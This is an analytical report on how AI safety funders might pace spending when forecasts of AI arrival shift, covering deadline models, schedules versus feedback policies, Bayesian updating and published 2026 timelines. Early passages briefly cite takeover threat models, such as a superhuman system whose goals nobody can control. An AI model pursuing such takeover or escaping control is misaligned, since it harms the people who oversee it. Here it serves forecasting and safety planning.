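# Fixed Schedules, Feedback Policies and Option Value When Beliefs About AI Arrival Change

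## What is being scheduled, and what does it mean for a plan to react?

AI safety work is research, institution-building and policy work meant to lower the chance that very capable artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Philanthropic funders pay for part of it, and they have to decide how fast to spend as well as which projects to fund. Instead of buying research this year, they can hold money back, earn a return on it and buy more research later, as long as that research comes soon enough to matter. Nobody knows when the work has to be done by, and a funder's beliefs about that deadline will change as time passes and evidence comes in.

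The simplest case is a funder who has a fixed endowment, has no income except the return on it, and wants only for AI development to go well. A researcher dividing the years of a career faces much the same problem, but money is easier to count.

### The date that matters

In this report, the deadline is *arrival*, the date at which AI becomes powerful enough that safety work done later no longer helps. This need not coincide with any well-known milestone. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that planners should care about the point of no return, the day when people working to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much. In one of his examples, it is already too late even though no AI has seized anything. A superhuman system is still confined to its developer's machines, but nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals its developers intend, and rivals are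 about to build their own. Kokotajlo allows that people may lose influence gradually over several years, so a single date is a simplification.

Forecasters mostly predict capability thresholds instead, and a planner has to pick one close to the deadline. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord picks AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because plans should generally pay off before then. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. The summary of his 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin describes the same threshold as the deadline for alignment.

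A forecast that wide has to be expressed as a *timeline distribution*, p(t), which gives the probability of arrival at each future date t. The Forethought essay breaks down Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term. His distribution is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a threshold that might come some years after his own point of no return. The last two columns are calculated from the first.

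| Presidential term | Chance of arrival during the term | Chance of no arrival before the term (from now) | Chance of arrival during the term, given none before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 28% | 100% | 28% |
| Next | 35% | 72% | 49% |
| The one after | 13% | 37% | 35% |
| All later terms | 24% | 24% | – |

The third column is the *survival probability*, a term from medical statistics. Here it means the probability that advanced AI has not yet arrived. Ord uses it to estimate the value of a book project. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. The project therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were no chance of transformative AI arriving first.

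The last column is a coarse version of the *hazard rate*, the probability of arrival in the next short period given that it has not happened yet, or p(t) divided by the survival probability at t. The rows cover periods of different lengths because the current term had less than three years left when the essay appeared. Per year, the hazard is roughly 0.12, then 0.17, then 0.11. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how to convert a hazard back into a probability, using the hazard of a catastrophe. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the chance of the event within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly less than 12% because the event can happen only once.

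### The deadline model

Money M, safety knowledge R and the rate of spending x are enough to state the funder's problem. The equations below simplify Cook and Corlouer's (2022) model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

dM/dt = r·M − x

dR/dt = x^η, with η between 0 and 1

U = ∫ p(t) · Q(R(t)) dt, taken over all future dates

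The first line tracks the funder's money, which grows at the rate of return r and falls with spending. The second converts spending into knowledge, and the exponent η makes each extra dollar in a given year buy less than the one before. In the third, Q(R) is the probability that things go well if AI arrives when the stock of knowledge is R. The funder chooses spending to maximize U, which is the sum of the chances of success at each date, weighted by the probability that AI arrives on that date.

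Cook and Corlouer run this system with r at 0.10, η at 0.3 and a starting endowment of $4,000 million. With those values, a funder who spends $400 million a year spends only the return on the endowment and adds about 6.0 units of knowledge a year. A funder who spends $800 million a year adds 7.4 units a year but runs out of money in just under seven years, with just over 51 units. The faster spender is better prepared if AI arrives within about eight and a half years, after which the slower spender has a growing lead. Which funder planned better depends on how much of p(t) lies on each side of that point and on what the extra knowledge is worth.

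Those figures depend heavily on *diminishing returns*. With η at 0.3, doubling a year's spending multiplies that year's new knowledge by only 1.23. Spreading $400 million evenly over four years yields about 2.6 times as much knowledge as spending it all in one, so a funder has good reason to avoid bursts even when the deadline looks close. Gan uses a different formula for a lab that moves computing power into safety research and gets a similar result. Raising the safety share twentyfold speeds up learning about 2.7 times, compared with 2.5 times under an exponent of 0.3. The agreement is weak evidence because both results rest on chosen values. Gan labels his as illustrative. Cook, who supplied the estimates for the 2022 model, says he spent at least five minutes on each and sometimes no more. His 90% interval for η runs from 0.1 to 0.6, and across that range doubling the spending adds between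 7% and 52% to the year's new knowledge.

Then there is the shape of Q. Cook and Corlouer make it an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

Q(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·(R − k)))

Here k is the amount of knowledge that gives an even chance of success, and s sets how steep the curve is. For their larger model they guess a 10% chance of success if AI arrived immediately and a steepness of 0.15. With those values, five more units of knowledge raise the chance from 10% to 19%, the next five raise it to 33%, and another five raise it to 51%. The curve then flattens, and the sixth block of five adds only 8 percentage points.

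So the early units are worth less than the ones that follow, and a funder may do best by saving. A funder with little money cannot reach the steep stretch before an early arrival, and may do better to save in case AI comes late. A rich funder can go straight for the steep stretch and should spend quickly. Cook and Corlouer see this pattern when they compare a fund with a tenth of their assumed endowment to one with ten times that endowment. The larger fund spends at a much higher rate, so no single percentage of capital is right for both.

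Other modellers do not use an S-curve. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build AGI, the probability of a safe outcome rises with research time at a diminishing rate from the start, so the first unit of work is the most valuable and no steeper stretch comes later. Both shapes are assumptions, and the choice between them matters for how a plan should react, because on an S-curve a few years' change in the expected date can determine whether research reaches the steep stretch.

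The model assumes that spending cannot delay arrival, that nobody outside the funder's control does safety research, and that money left over at arrival is worth nothing. Cook and Corlouer think that leaving out other people's research is probably the biggest weakness of their larger model too. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a spending model on the Effective Altruism Forum, does give capital left over at arrival a value, equal to its logarithm.

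### Two kinds of plan

In that forum model, all donors act as one and choose an amount to spend for each decade over two centuries, so a plan is a list of twenty numbers. Any such list, or in continuous time any function x(t) of the date alone, is a *fixed schedule*, which control engineers call open-loop. Spending can rise, fall or stop under a fixed schedule, but the funder sets every amount at the start and keeps to it until arrival, whatever other evidence appears.

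A *feedback policy*, or closed-loop policy, is a rule

x = μ(t, M, b)

that gives the spending at each date from the date itself, the resources left and the *belief state* b, meaning the probabilities the planner holds at that moment. M stands here for resources in general, including the knowledge already built up. The belief state can be very simple. In Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, a funder is unsure whether a "short timelines" or a "medium timelines" model is right, so b is one number, the probability of the short one.

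Russo (2023), in *Course Notes On Dynamic Optimization (Fall 2023)*, introduces the two kinds of control with the example of keeping a shop in stock. Each period the owner places an order, customers buy an unpredictable amount, and whatever is left carries over. Suppose that weekly demand is 10 or 20 crates with equal probability, that the shelves start empty, and that the owner orders at the start of each of two weeks. If the owner must fix both orders in advance and never wants to run out, each order has to be 20, which leaves 10 spare crates on average. If the owner can check the shelf before the second order, topping it up to 20 also prevents running out, but leaves only 5 spare crates on average. Fixing the orders at 20 and 10 would also cut the surplus, but the shop would run short one time in four.

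The second owner knew no more than the first on the opening day, but had the advantage of having chosen a rule ("top up to 20") instead of a number. Bertsekas (2017), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming*, treats this as the major distinction in the subject: the planner optimises over a sequence of functions, one per period, instead of a sequence of actions. A policy is therefore much larger than a schedule. A ten-year schedule with one decision a year has ten entries, while a policy over the same period that distinguishes five levels of money and three belief states has 150, of which the funder will use only ten.

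A fixed schedule is also a policy, one whose spending does not depend on resources or beliefs. The best policy's expected success is therefore at least as high as the best schedule's, as long as finding and following the policy uses no resources. Russo notes that people often call this gap the value of information. The gap is zero, for example, in a problem without randomness, where MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* points out that open-loop control does as well as closed-loop because the planner can work out in advance everything there is to observe.

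As far as money goes, the deadline model is nearly such a problem. If r is certain and no new donors appear, the funder can calculate today what any schedule will leave in the bank in 2031, so checking the balance then adds no information. The rule "spend 5% of what is left each year" is then equivalent to a fixed schedule. When returns are uncertain, the same rule does react, because a bad year in the markets cuts the next year's grants. But it still doesn't respond when news about AI changes the belief state, which is the input that matters to a funder worried about timelines.

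A full feedback policy takes later reactions to evidence into account when setting the first year's spending. Under rolling re-planning, a funder draws up the best fixed schedule every January and follows it until the next. This funder also reacts to evidence, but chooses each schedule as if it would never be revised.

### What there is to learn

A funder might revise its beliefs about when AI will arrive, what the safety problem looks like, and how productive safety work is. These beliefs enter the deadline model in different places.

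News about the date changes p(t) and leaves the rest alone. Cook's funder, torn between two timeline models, is a pure case.

Learning what the problem looks like changes which research counts towards R. In a 2014 paper on the timing of work against existential risk, Ord lists "nearsightedness" as one consideration, meaning that people see a distant danger less clearly and more of their effort misses it. Cook and Corlouer guess that if AGI did not arrive until 2050, between 1% and 30% of research on the large language models of 2022 would still be useful. This gives funders some reason to wait even if they know the exact arrival date.

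Productivity is the rate at which effort turns into safety, the x^η term. Gan isolates it by fixing the timetable and leaving the productivity of safety research unknown. In his scenario, a regulator caps the monthly hazard of catastrophe and allows at most 30 months of development. At the productivity he starts from, a lab that put all its computing power into safety would need at least 17.2 months to get its final model under the cap. At half that productivity, it would need more than 34 months, so no plan could meet both limits. The starting value comes from another group's judgments about risk and was never measured, but the example shows how badly a plan can fail without any surprise about dates.

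Learning about the arrival date is the central case when choosing between a schedule and a policy under uncertain timelines. The other two kinds of learning matter when they change the answer, as they sometimes will, because one event can provide several kinds of information. A new AI system that exceeds forecasts brings the expected date nearer, which on its own may be a reason to spend faster. But if the same system works in a way that makes much of the current research irrelevant, the funder may do better to hold some of the money until researchers have had time to study the system.

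## Does a fixed schedule already allow for years in which AI does not arrive?

In the deadline model, a fixed schedule loses nothing by being unable to change when years pass without AI arriving. Suppose a funder adopts such a schedule and AI does not arrive in the first five years. The funder now knows that the deadline did not fall in those years, which it could not have known at the start. But the entry for year six takes effect only if AI has not arrived by then, so the funder was already choosing for that case when it wrote the entry.

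### Why the best plan stays the best

The funder's objective U, the weighted sum of its chances of success, splits in two at any later date τ:

U = ∫ p(t) · Q(R(t)) dt (dates up to τ) + ∫ p(t) · Q(R(t)) dt (dates after τ)

If AI has not arrived by τ, the first part no longer matters. The probabilities of the remaining dates have to add up to 1 again, and Bayes' rule achieves this by dividing each of them by the survival probability at τ, written S(τ). A funder who plans afresh at τ therefore maximizes

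1/S(τ) · ∫ p(t) · Q(R(t)) dt (dates after τ)

starting from the money and knowledge that the schedule has produced so far. No later spending can change S(τ), and dividing the score of every option by the same number leaves their order as it was. If some other continuation did score higher at τ, the funder could have written it into the original schedule from τ onwards and raised U from the start. The original would then not have been the best schedule.

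Kokotajlo's distribution illustrates this. He gives 35%, 13% and 24% to the three periods after the current presidential term. If the term ends without arrival, dividing by 0.72 raises these to 49%, 18% and 33%. Suppose the funder can then spend its money in one of two ways. The quick option has a 40%, 50% or 55% chance of success if AI arrives in the first, second or third of these periods, and the slow option has a 30%, 60% or 70% chance. Judged today, the quick option adds 33.7 percentage points to U and the slow one adds 35.1. Judged at the end of the term, their chances of success are 46.8% and 48.8%. The slow option is better by the same ratio at both times.

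As long as non-arrival is the only news, a feedback policy μ(t, M, b) has no advantage over a fixed schedule. The funder still has decisions to make in only one history, the one in which AI has not yet arrived, and it can calculate its future belief state b along that history before the first year begins. The policy therefore gives one amount for each date, which is a schedule. Rolling re-planning each January produces the same amounts.

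Feedback usually helps when something is random, but it doesn't help with the random arrival date here, because arrival in this model only ends the problem. *Deterministic control of randomly-terminated processes* (Andrews and Vladimirsky, 2013) studies systems that behave predictably until they stop at a random moment. If the process has a chance h of stopping after each step, the planner can treat it as one that never stops, give each step 1 − h times the weight of the step before, and add h times the penalty for ending there to each step's loss. A 3% yearly chance of stopping then acts as a discount factor of 0.97. The new problem has no randomness, so a fixed schedule does as well as a feedback policy.

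### What has to stay the same

The result holds only if the funder still believes the original distribution, updated by Bayes' rule only to rule out the years that have passed. The funder's money and knowledge must also match the levels expected under the schedule, and Q, η and the rate of return must be unchanged. A market crash or a new research result would violate one of these conditions.

Reusing an old forecast is a less obvious way to break them. Some people say every year that AI is about 15 years away, with the same spread around that figure. This is correct if they are sure the hazard is constant, because the distribution of the remaining wait then doesn't depend on how long they have already waited. With any other distribution, a forecast of "15 years from now" made in year five reflects a different belief from the one used to set the schedule, and the best plan will change with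 it.

Impatience adds another condition, because some funders may care about how soon success comes as well as how likely it is. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of wealth over a lifetime of unknown length, which is nearly the funder's problem. He proved that a Bayesian planner will keep to the original plan if and only if the planner discounts delay at a constant rate. Someone who takes 10% off for a delay of one year but only another 2% for the second year will want to revise the plan a year later, when the second year has become the first. The objective U contains no impatience, which counts as a constant rate of zero. Halevy's theorem holds whether the hazard rises, falls or does both.

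### Two possible hazard rates

The equivalence is harder to accept when non-arrival changes the funder's beliefs a lot. Suppose a funder thinks the chance of arrival is either 30% every year or 3% every year, and gives the two equal credence. The chance of arrival in the first year is the average, 16.5%. Each year without AI is evidence against the higher rate, because the chance of five years without AI is only 17% with a 30% hazard, compared with 86% with a 3% hazard.

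| Years without arrival | Credence in the 30% hazard | Chance of arrival in the next year | Chance of getting this far, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 42% | 14.3% | 84% |
| 3 | 27% | 10.4% | 63% |
| 5 | 16% | 7.4% | 51% |
| 10 | 4% | 4.0% | 38% |

After five years without AI, the funder has lowered its credence in the theory that gives a 30% annual chance of arrival from 50% to 16%, and its estimate for the coming year from 16.5% to 7.4%. It could have worked out the new estimate on the first day. The chance that AI would arrive in the sixth year was then half of 0.7⁵ × 0.30 plus half of 0.97⁵ × 0.03, or 3.8%, and the chance that it would not arrive in the first five years was 51%. Dividing the first by the second gives 7.4%, the same figure that the funder reaches by updating year by year. A schedule based on the mixture of the two theories already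 used the 3.8%, so the funder has no reason to change it after updating.

A funder who applied the average hazard of 16.5% to every future year would put the chance of 20 years without arrival at under 3%, whereas the mixture gives 27%. The funder would probably spend too fast, and after five years it would see that its schedule no longer fitted its beliefs. The mistake was in the original distribution, so a better calculation on the first day would have avoided it without any feedback.

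### A hazard that could have any value

Few people would limit themselves to two hazards. A convenient way to spread belief over all positive values is the Gamma distribution, with a density proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ), where λ is the unknown hazard. The letter b here is a number of years and has nothing to do with the belief state. If the hazard is λ, the chance of t years without arrival is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives λ^(a−1) · e^(−(b+t)λ), which is another Gamma distribution with b + t in place of b. The expected hazard is therefore

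a / (b + t)

With a at 1 and b at 10, the hazard starts at 10% a year, falls to 6.7% after five years without arrival and reaches 5% after ten. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) used an unknown constant hazard to explain why people in experiments are more sensitive to a delay when it comes soon. Researchers had often read this pattern as a sign that people would go back on their plans. Halevy shows that the pattern need not imply this, and that his theorem still holds when the planner does not know the hazard.

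The best-known use of this kind of updating for AI is Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Davidson asked what someone should believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and since then had heard only how much effort was going into the field and that AGI did not yet exist. By AGI he means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the framework as a sequence of trials, each of which either produces AGI or fails. If the first trial has a 1 in N chance of success, then after n failures the chance for the next one is

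1 / (N + n/v)

where v sets how firmly the starting estimate holds against new evidence. This is the Gamma formula in discrete form, with a equal to v and b equal to v × N.

Davidson's central choices are N = 300 and v = 1, with one trial per calendar year. By the start of 2020, 64 failures had lowered the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, a drop of less than a fifth. Under Laplace's rule of succession, an older formula that starts from a chance of 1 in 2, the same failures lower it to 1 in 66. This update is much larger because the rule's starting point is so optimistic, implying that researchers in 1956 had a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it soon. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have expected a very long wait from the start.

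Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. He combined several versions of the framework, including one in which AGI is impossible, and shifted weight towards the versions under which AGI's absence so far was most likely. This is the two-hazard calculation with more hypotheses. The estimate dates from 2021 and deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems were and how quickly they were improving, so it is only a starting point for a forecast. Davidson also says that his arguments for the value of N, the most important input, are all fairly weak.

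A year without AI does not always lower the expected hazard for the next year. In some of Davidson's versions, a trial is a percentage increase in total research effort or in the computing power used for the largest systems. Many trials can then fit into one year if these grow quickly. His central estimate for 2036 is 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. Halevy gives a formula for a similar case, in which a person's risk of death rises with age but each year of survival teaches them that they are probably hardier than they feared. Applied to AI, with a starting hazard of 10% and a equal to 1, the formula gives an expected hazard after ten years without arrival of 7.2% if the underlying hazard grows by 5% a year, and 13.5% if it grows by 15%. The original distribution already includes both the growth and the learning, so a schedule based on it allows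 for both.

### Why the median date recedes

Median forecasts of AI arrival usually have to move later as years pass without it, which partly explains the occasional complaint that AI is always the same number of years away. The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches one half. After some years without arrival, the new median is the date that splits the remaining probability in half, which is later than the old median unless the forecaster had given those years no chance of arrival.

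How fast the median arrival date moves depends on the hazard. If AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years, the median is 20 years away at the start and 15 years away after ten years without AI, so the date slips by half a year per year. With a known constant hazard, it slips by one year per year. It can also slip faster. In the Gamma example with a = 1 and b = 10, the date moves from year 10 to year 30 after a decade without AI. In the two-hazard example, it moves from year 6 to year 22 after five years without AI.

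The median in the example moves by 16 years even though nobody has made an error. Of 1,000 worlds that fit the funder's beliefs, AI arrives within five years in about 487, and forecasters there find that their median was too late. In the other 513, the median moves later. Anyone who looks only at those 513 will conclude that forecasters are biased towards early dates, because that sample omits the worlds where AI arrived before the median date.

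A forecaster's original distribution also provides a check on their record, because it implies how much later the median arrival date should move after each year without arrival. If the date moves later than that, the forecaster has changed their mind for some other reason or made a mistake. If it stays the same or moves earlier, other evidence, such as benchmark results, must have outweighed the year without arrival.

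### Older models with the same structure

Economists studied this problem in the 1970s, when they asked how fast a society should use up a resource such as oil if someone may invent a substitute at an unknown date. Dasgupta and Heal (1974) studied it together with capital accumulation. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981), in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, describe and extend their result. At any date before the invention, the planner's remaining objective is the original one divided by the probability that the invention has not happened yet, so the planner follows the original solution until the invention and only then replans.

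In these models the hazard acts like an addition to the interest rate. The planner adds the whole hazard if the invention would make the remaining stock worthless, which is the case Dasgupta and Heal had treated, and only part of it if the stock would keep some of its value. Similarly, the hazard counts in full against holding money for a funder whose leftover money would be worth nothing after arrival, but only in part for a funder who would still have other good uses for it.

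Dasgupta and Stiglitz also found that no single date can replace the distribution. A planner who knows when the substitute will come should let the stock run out on a date set in advance, but if the date is uncertain, some stock should remain until the invention happens. Similarly, some safety funding should remain for as long as AI has not arrived, provided that the first dollars in any year buy the most knowledge. A schedule that treats a median of 2038 as certain does not allow for non-arrival, because it leaves nothing to spend in 2039. Compared with planning for the average date, uncertainty called for using a large stock more slowly and, under many demand conditions, a small one faster. Dasgupta and Stiglitz warn against relying on this comparison, partly because they could not vary the spread of dates without also changing the average.

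Michael Dickens's 2021 model of AI safety donors, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gives a fixed schedule of this kind, although the schedule can sound like a reaction to events. Donors should spend little or nothing while AGI is very unlikely, about 3% of their capital a year in the decades around the median date, and less after that if AGI has still not arrived.

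| Median date of AGI | Recommended spending, as a share of capital |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year |
| Around 2050 | A peak of about 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

In the first row, the fall from 5% to 1–2% happens only if AGI has not appeared after ten years. But the program that solves the model sets the amounts for all twenty decades at once, and the second decade's amount is lower because Dickens gave AGI's arrival date a log-normal distribution. This distribution has a long tail, so the longer donors wait without AGI, the longer they should expect to keep waiting. In reply to a reader, Dickens also sketched a version for labour instead of money, though he was unsure he had modelled it correctly. Its schedule has a similar shape. People spend three decades only on recruiting and training others, then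 put about 30% of each decade's labour into research from 2050 to 2080, and after that return almost entirely to recruiting.

The spending rates are rough. The model assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, and in an earlier draft that gave no value to leftover capital, donors spent a much larger share of the budget each decade. The rows also don't show how a donor should respond to news, because each one describes a donor who holds that median from the start. Nothing in the model except the passing of time could move a donor from one row to another.

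### When nobody can say whether AI has arrived

All of this assumes that the funder can tell each year whether AI has arrived. A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* suggested that people may face "some degree of AGI-ness" instead of a clear result, and also denied that there was a clear-cut first trial. Davidson says he might have chosen the same inputs for a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI, which he lists as a weakness. Two people could therefore share his starting estimate, look at the same system, and disagree about whether the run of failures is over. The deadline in this model may be even harder to observe, as in Kokotajlo's example of the confined superhuman system.

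Late recognition of AI's arrival does not by itself change the best schedule. Suppose that in the two-hazard example people always take two years to realize that AI has arrived. After five years with no recognized arrival, the funder knows only that AI had not arrived by the end of year three. Its credence in the 30% hazard is 27% instead of 16%, and there is an 18% chance that AI has already arrived. If it has, spending will not help, so the spending decision matters only in the other 82% of cases. In those cases, the credence is 16% and the hazard for the coming year is 7.4%, the same as with immediate recognition. The original schedule is therefore still best if leftover money is worthless. If the money has other uses after arrival, the funder needs to allow for the delay when it first draws up the schedule, because it may pay for up to two years of research that comes too late.

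Gradual arrival is a bigger problem. If AI systems take over some kinds of work years before others, or if people lose their influence a little at a time, then "not yet" covers many different situations. A funder might reach year six with AI doing half of all research, or almost none. AI has not fully arrived in either case, but the funder should have very different expectations for the next few years in each. A fixed schedule has only one entry for year six, which the funder has to use in both cases.

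## What evidence changes beliefs about arrival, and how far have they moved?

If a funder finds in year six that AI is doing half of all research, how far it should change its forecast depends on how much the predictions for that year differ among the theories it takes seriously.

### How one signal changes a probability

Take a funder torn between a short-timelines model and a long-timelines model, with b as the probability of the short one. Suppose b is 40%, and the funder watches for one signal over the coming year: an AI system completing, without help, a research project that would take a skilled team a month. The short model gives this a 60% chance of happening within the year and the long model gives it 20%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is 3. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

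odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The funder starts with odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. If the signal appears, the odds become 2 to 1 and b rises to 67%. If the year passes without it, the ratio is 40% divided by 80%, or one half, so the odds fall to 1 to 3 and b to 25%.

Even a very impressive result can leave b unchanged. If the project had a 95% chance of success under both models, the ratio would be 1 and the funder would learn nothing from its success about which model is right. The ratio depends on how probable the result is under each model, but people who react to a new AI system often notice that it fits a short timeline without checking how well it fits a long one.

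Ratios from several signals multiply only if the signals are independent under each model. If they are, three benchmark results with a ratio of 3 each would multiply the odds by 27 and raise b from 40% to 95%. But if the three benchmarks test much the same skill, the second and third results add almost nothing to the first, and b should rise only to about 67%.

The funder also needs to turn b into a timeline distribution. If the short model gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and the long model gives 10%, the funder's overall estimate is 26% today. That estimate rises to 37% if the signal appears and falls to 20% if it doesn't.

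### Why today's probability has to be the average of tomorrow's

The signal has a 36% chance of appearing, by the funder's figures. The funder's probability would rise to 36.7% if it appears and fall to 20% if it doesn't, so the average is 0.36 × 36.7% + 0.64 × 20%, or 26%, which is today's figure. For any signal, today's probability that AI arrives by a fixed date has to equal the average probability the funder expects to hold after the news. If the funder expected that average to be higher, it would already have reason to raise its probability.

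The rule constrains only the average change in a belief, so a person can still know which way their belief will probably move. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) gives an example about the risk of AI catastrophe rather than the arrival date. Someone is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their current estimate is 42%. There is an 80% chance that their estimate will rise by 8 points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32, which makes the average change zero. Forecasts of arrival by a fixed date often have the opposite pattern. In a typical year AI does not arrive and the probability falls slightly, but there is a small chance that AI arrives and the probability jumps to 100%.

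The rule does not apply to every number that forecasters publish. The median arrival date predictably moves later as years pass without AI, and the chance of arrival "within five years" refers to a different period depending on when the forecast is made.

Carlsmith also points out that the chance of a probability ever growing x-fold is at most 1 in x. A funder that gives arrival by 2030 a 10% chance can give at most a 20% chance to its estimate ever reaching 50%, because a greater chance would by itself put today's estimate above 10%. This limits how often a funder with a feedback policy can expect to use its response to very short timelines. If it thinks it will probably need that response, its current probability of short timelines is too low.

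Carlsmith found this mistake in his own work. In a 2021 report he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. These figures implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe once such systems existed, but when he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more worried than that. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate, though when he wrote the report he should have considered such a change less than 50% likely. He thinks the mistake arises because a distant event feels unreal until it is concrete, so people give the conditional estimate without really imagining the condition. A funder can run the same check on arrival dates by asking what it would believe if a particular signal appeared and what it would believe if it didn't, then comparing the probability-weighted average with its current forecast.

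If an earlier estimate was wrong, he recommends admitting it and changing the number rather than keeping it for consistency. A funder that does this should still record the change as an error correction, because it doesn't reflect new evidence about AI.

### Testing whether a forecaster moves too much

Repeated swings back and forth are easier to fault than a single change of mind. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that someone following Bayes' rule has less than a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times in a row. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turn this idea into a general test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*.

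They measure *movement* by squaring each change in a probability and adding the squares up. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If p′ is the next probability, the rule on averages implies that the expected square of the change is

E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)]

The right-hand side is the expected fall in uncertainty, so on average movement equals the uncertainty removed. In the worked example, b starts at 40%, where uncertainty is 0.24. The signal moves b to either 67% or 25%, and uncertainty falls to 0.20 on average. The average squared change in b is 0.04, which equals that fall.

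When a question resolves, all its initial uncertainty disappears. For a belief that starts at 50%, the expected total movement until then, measured as the sum of squared changes in probability, is therefore 0.25, regardless of what evidence arrives or in how many steps. A funder that starts at 26% for arrival by 2030 should expect total movement of about 0.19. If its estimate shifts by 10 points every month, it will pass that figure in 20 months, perhaps before the question resolves.

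A single record of movement above the expected figure is weak evidence that somebody reacts too much. In an earlier version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show that for a question starting at 50%, a Bayesian has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 5. They lower this cut-off to 2.69 with a further argument, and based on simulations they suggest that the true cut-off is nearer 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take 33 swings of 20 percentage points each. A single record of very small movements also can't show that somebody reacts too little, because a Bayesian who has received little evidence would have the same record.

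The test is much stronger with many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and people whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others. On a large sports betting exchange, movement nearly equaled the fall in uncertainty once Augenblick and Rabin had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found a far larger excess in a nationally representative survey of people forecasting their own pay, where movement was 518% of the reduction in uncertainty. Brown and Chan's simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain this.

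Beliefs can move too much when people read too much into new evidence or forget old evidence, and too little when people ignore signals or interpret them to fit an existing view. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. In AI, weak signals arrive every week and a strong one may come once in several years. A funder with these habits would keep adjusting its grants in response to product launches and then respond too little to the one result that should change its plans.

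### How published timelines have moved

Few published AI forecasts can be tested this way, because most are median dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that no sequence of expected values is suspicious on its own. An estimate that keeps jumping between 0.01 and 0.99 would be remarkable if the answer had to be 0 or 1, but ordinary if it could be anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. Judging whether revisions are too large therefore requires the forecaster's whole distribution. For a distribution as wide as Ord's, a revision of a year or two is small.

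Revisions of that size have been common. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, at the AI Futures Project, forecast the *Automated Coder*, which they define as AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, both men moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, three months after their previous forecast. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the median for "weakly general AI" moved later. Successive copies of its question list gave April 2027, then November 2027 and, in late July 2026, August 2028.

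Two other forecasts use more demanding thresholds. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, presents a deliberately conservative model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

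| Forecaster | Event | Latest median | Earlier median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (April 2026) | Late 2029 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 (April 2026) | Early 2032 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 (July 2026) | April 2027 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 (July 2026) | – |
| METR | More than 99% of AI research and development automated | Late 2032 (February 2026) | – |
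| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it comes before 2100 (spring 2026) | – |

The experts' overall median is later than the 2050 shown in the last row. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed, and 2050 is the median only for those cases. Half of 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute's superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, gave 2047 on the same condition. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

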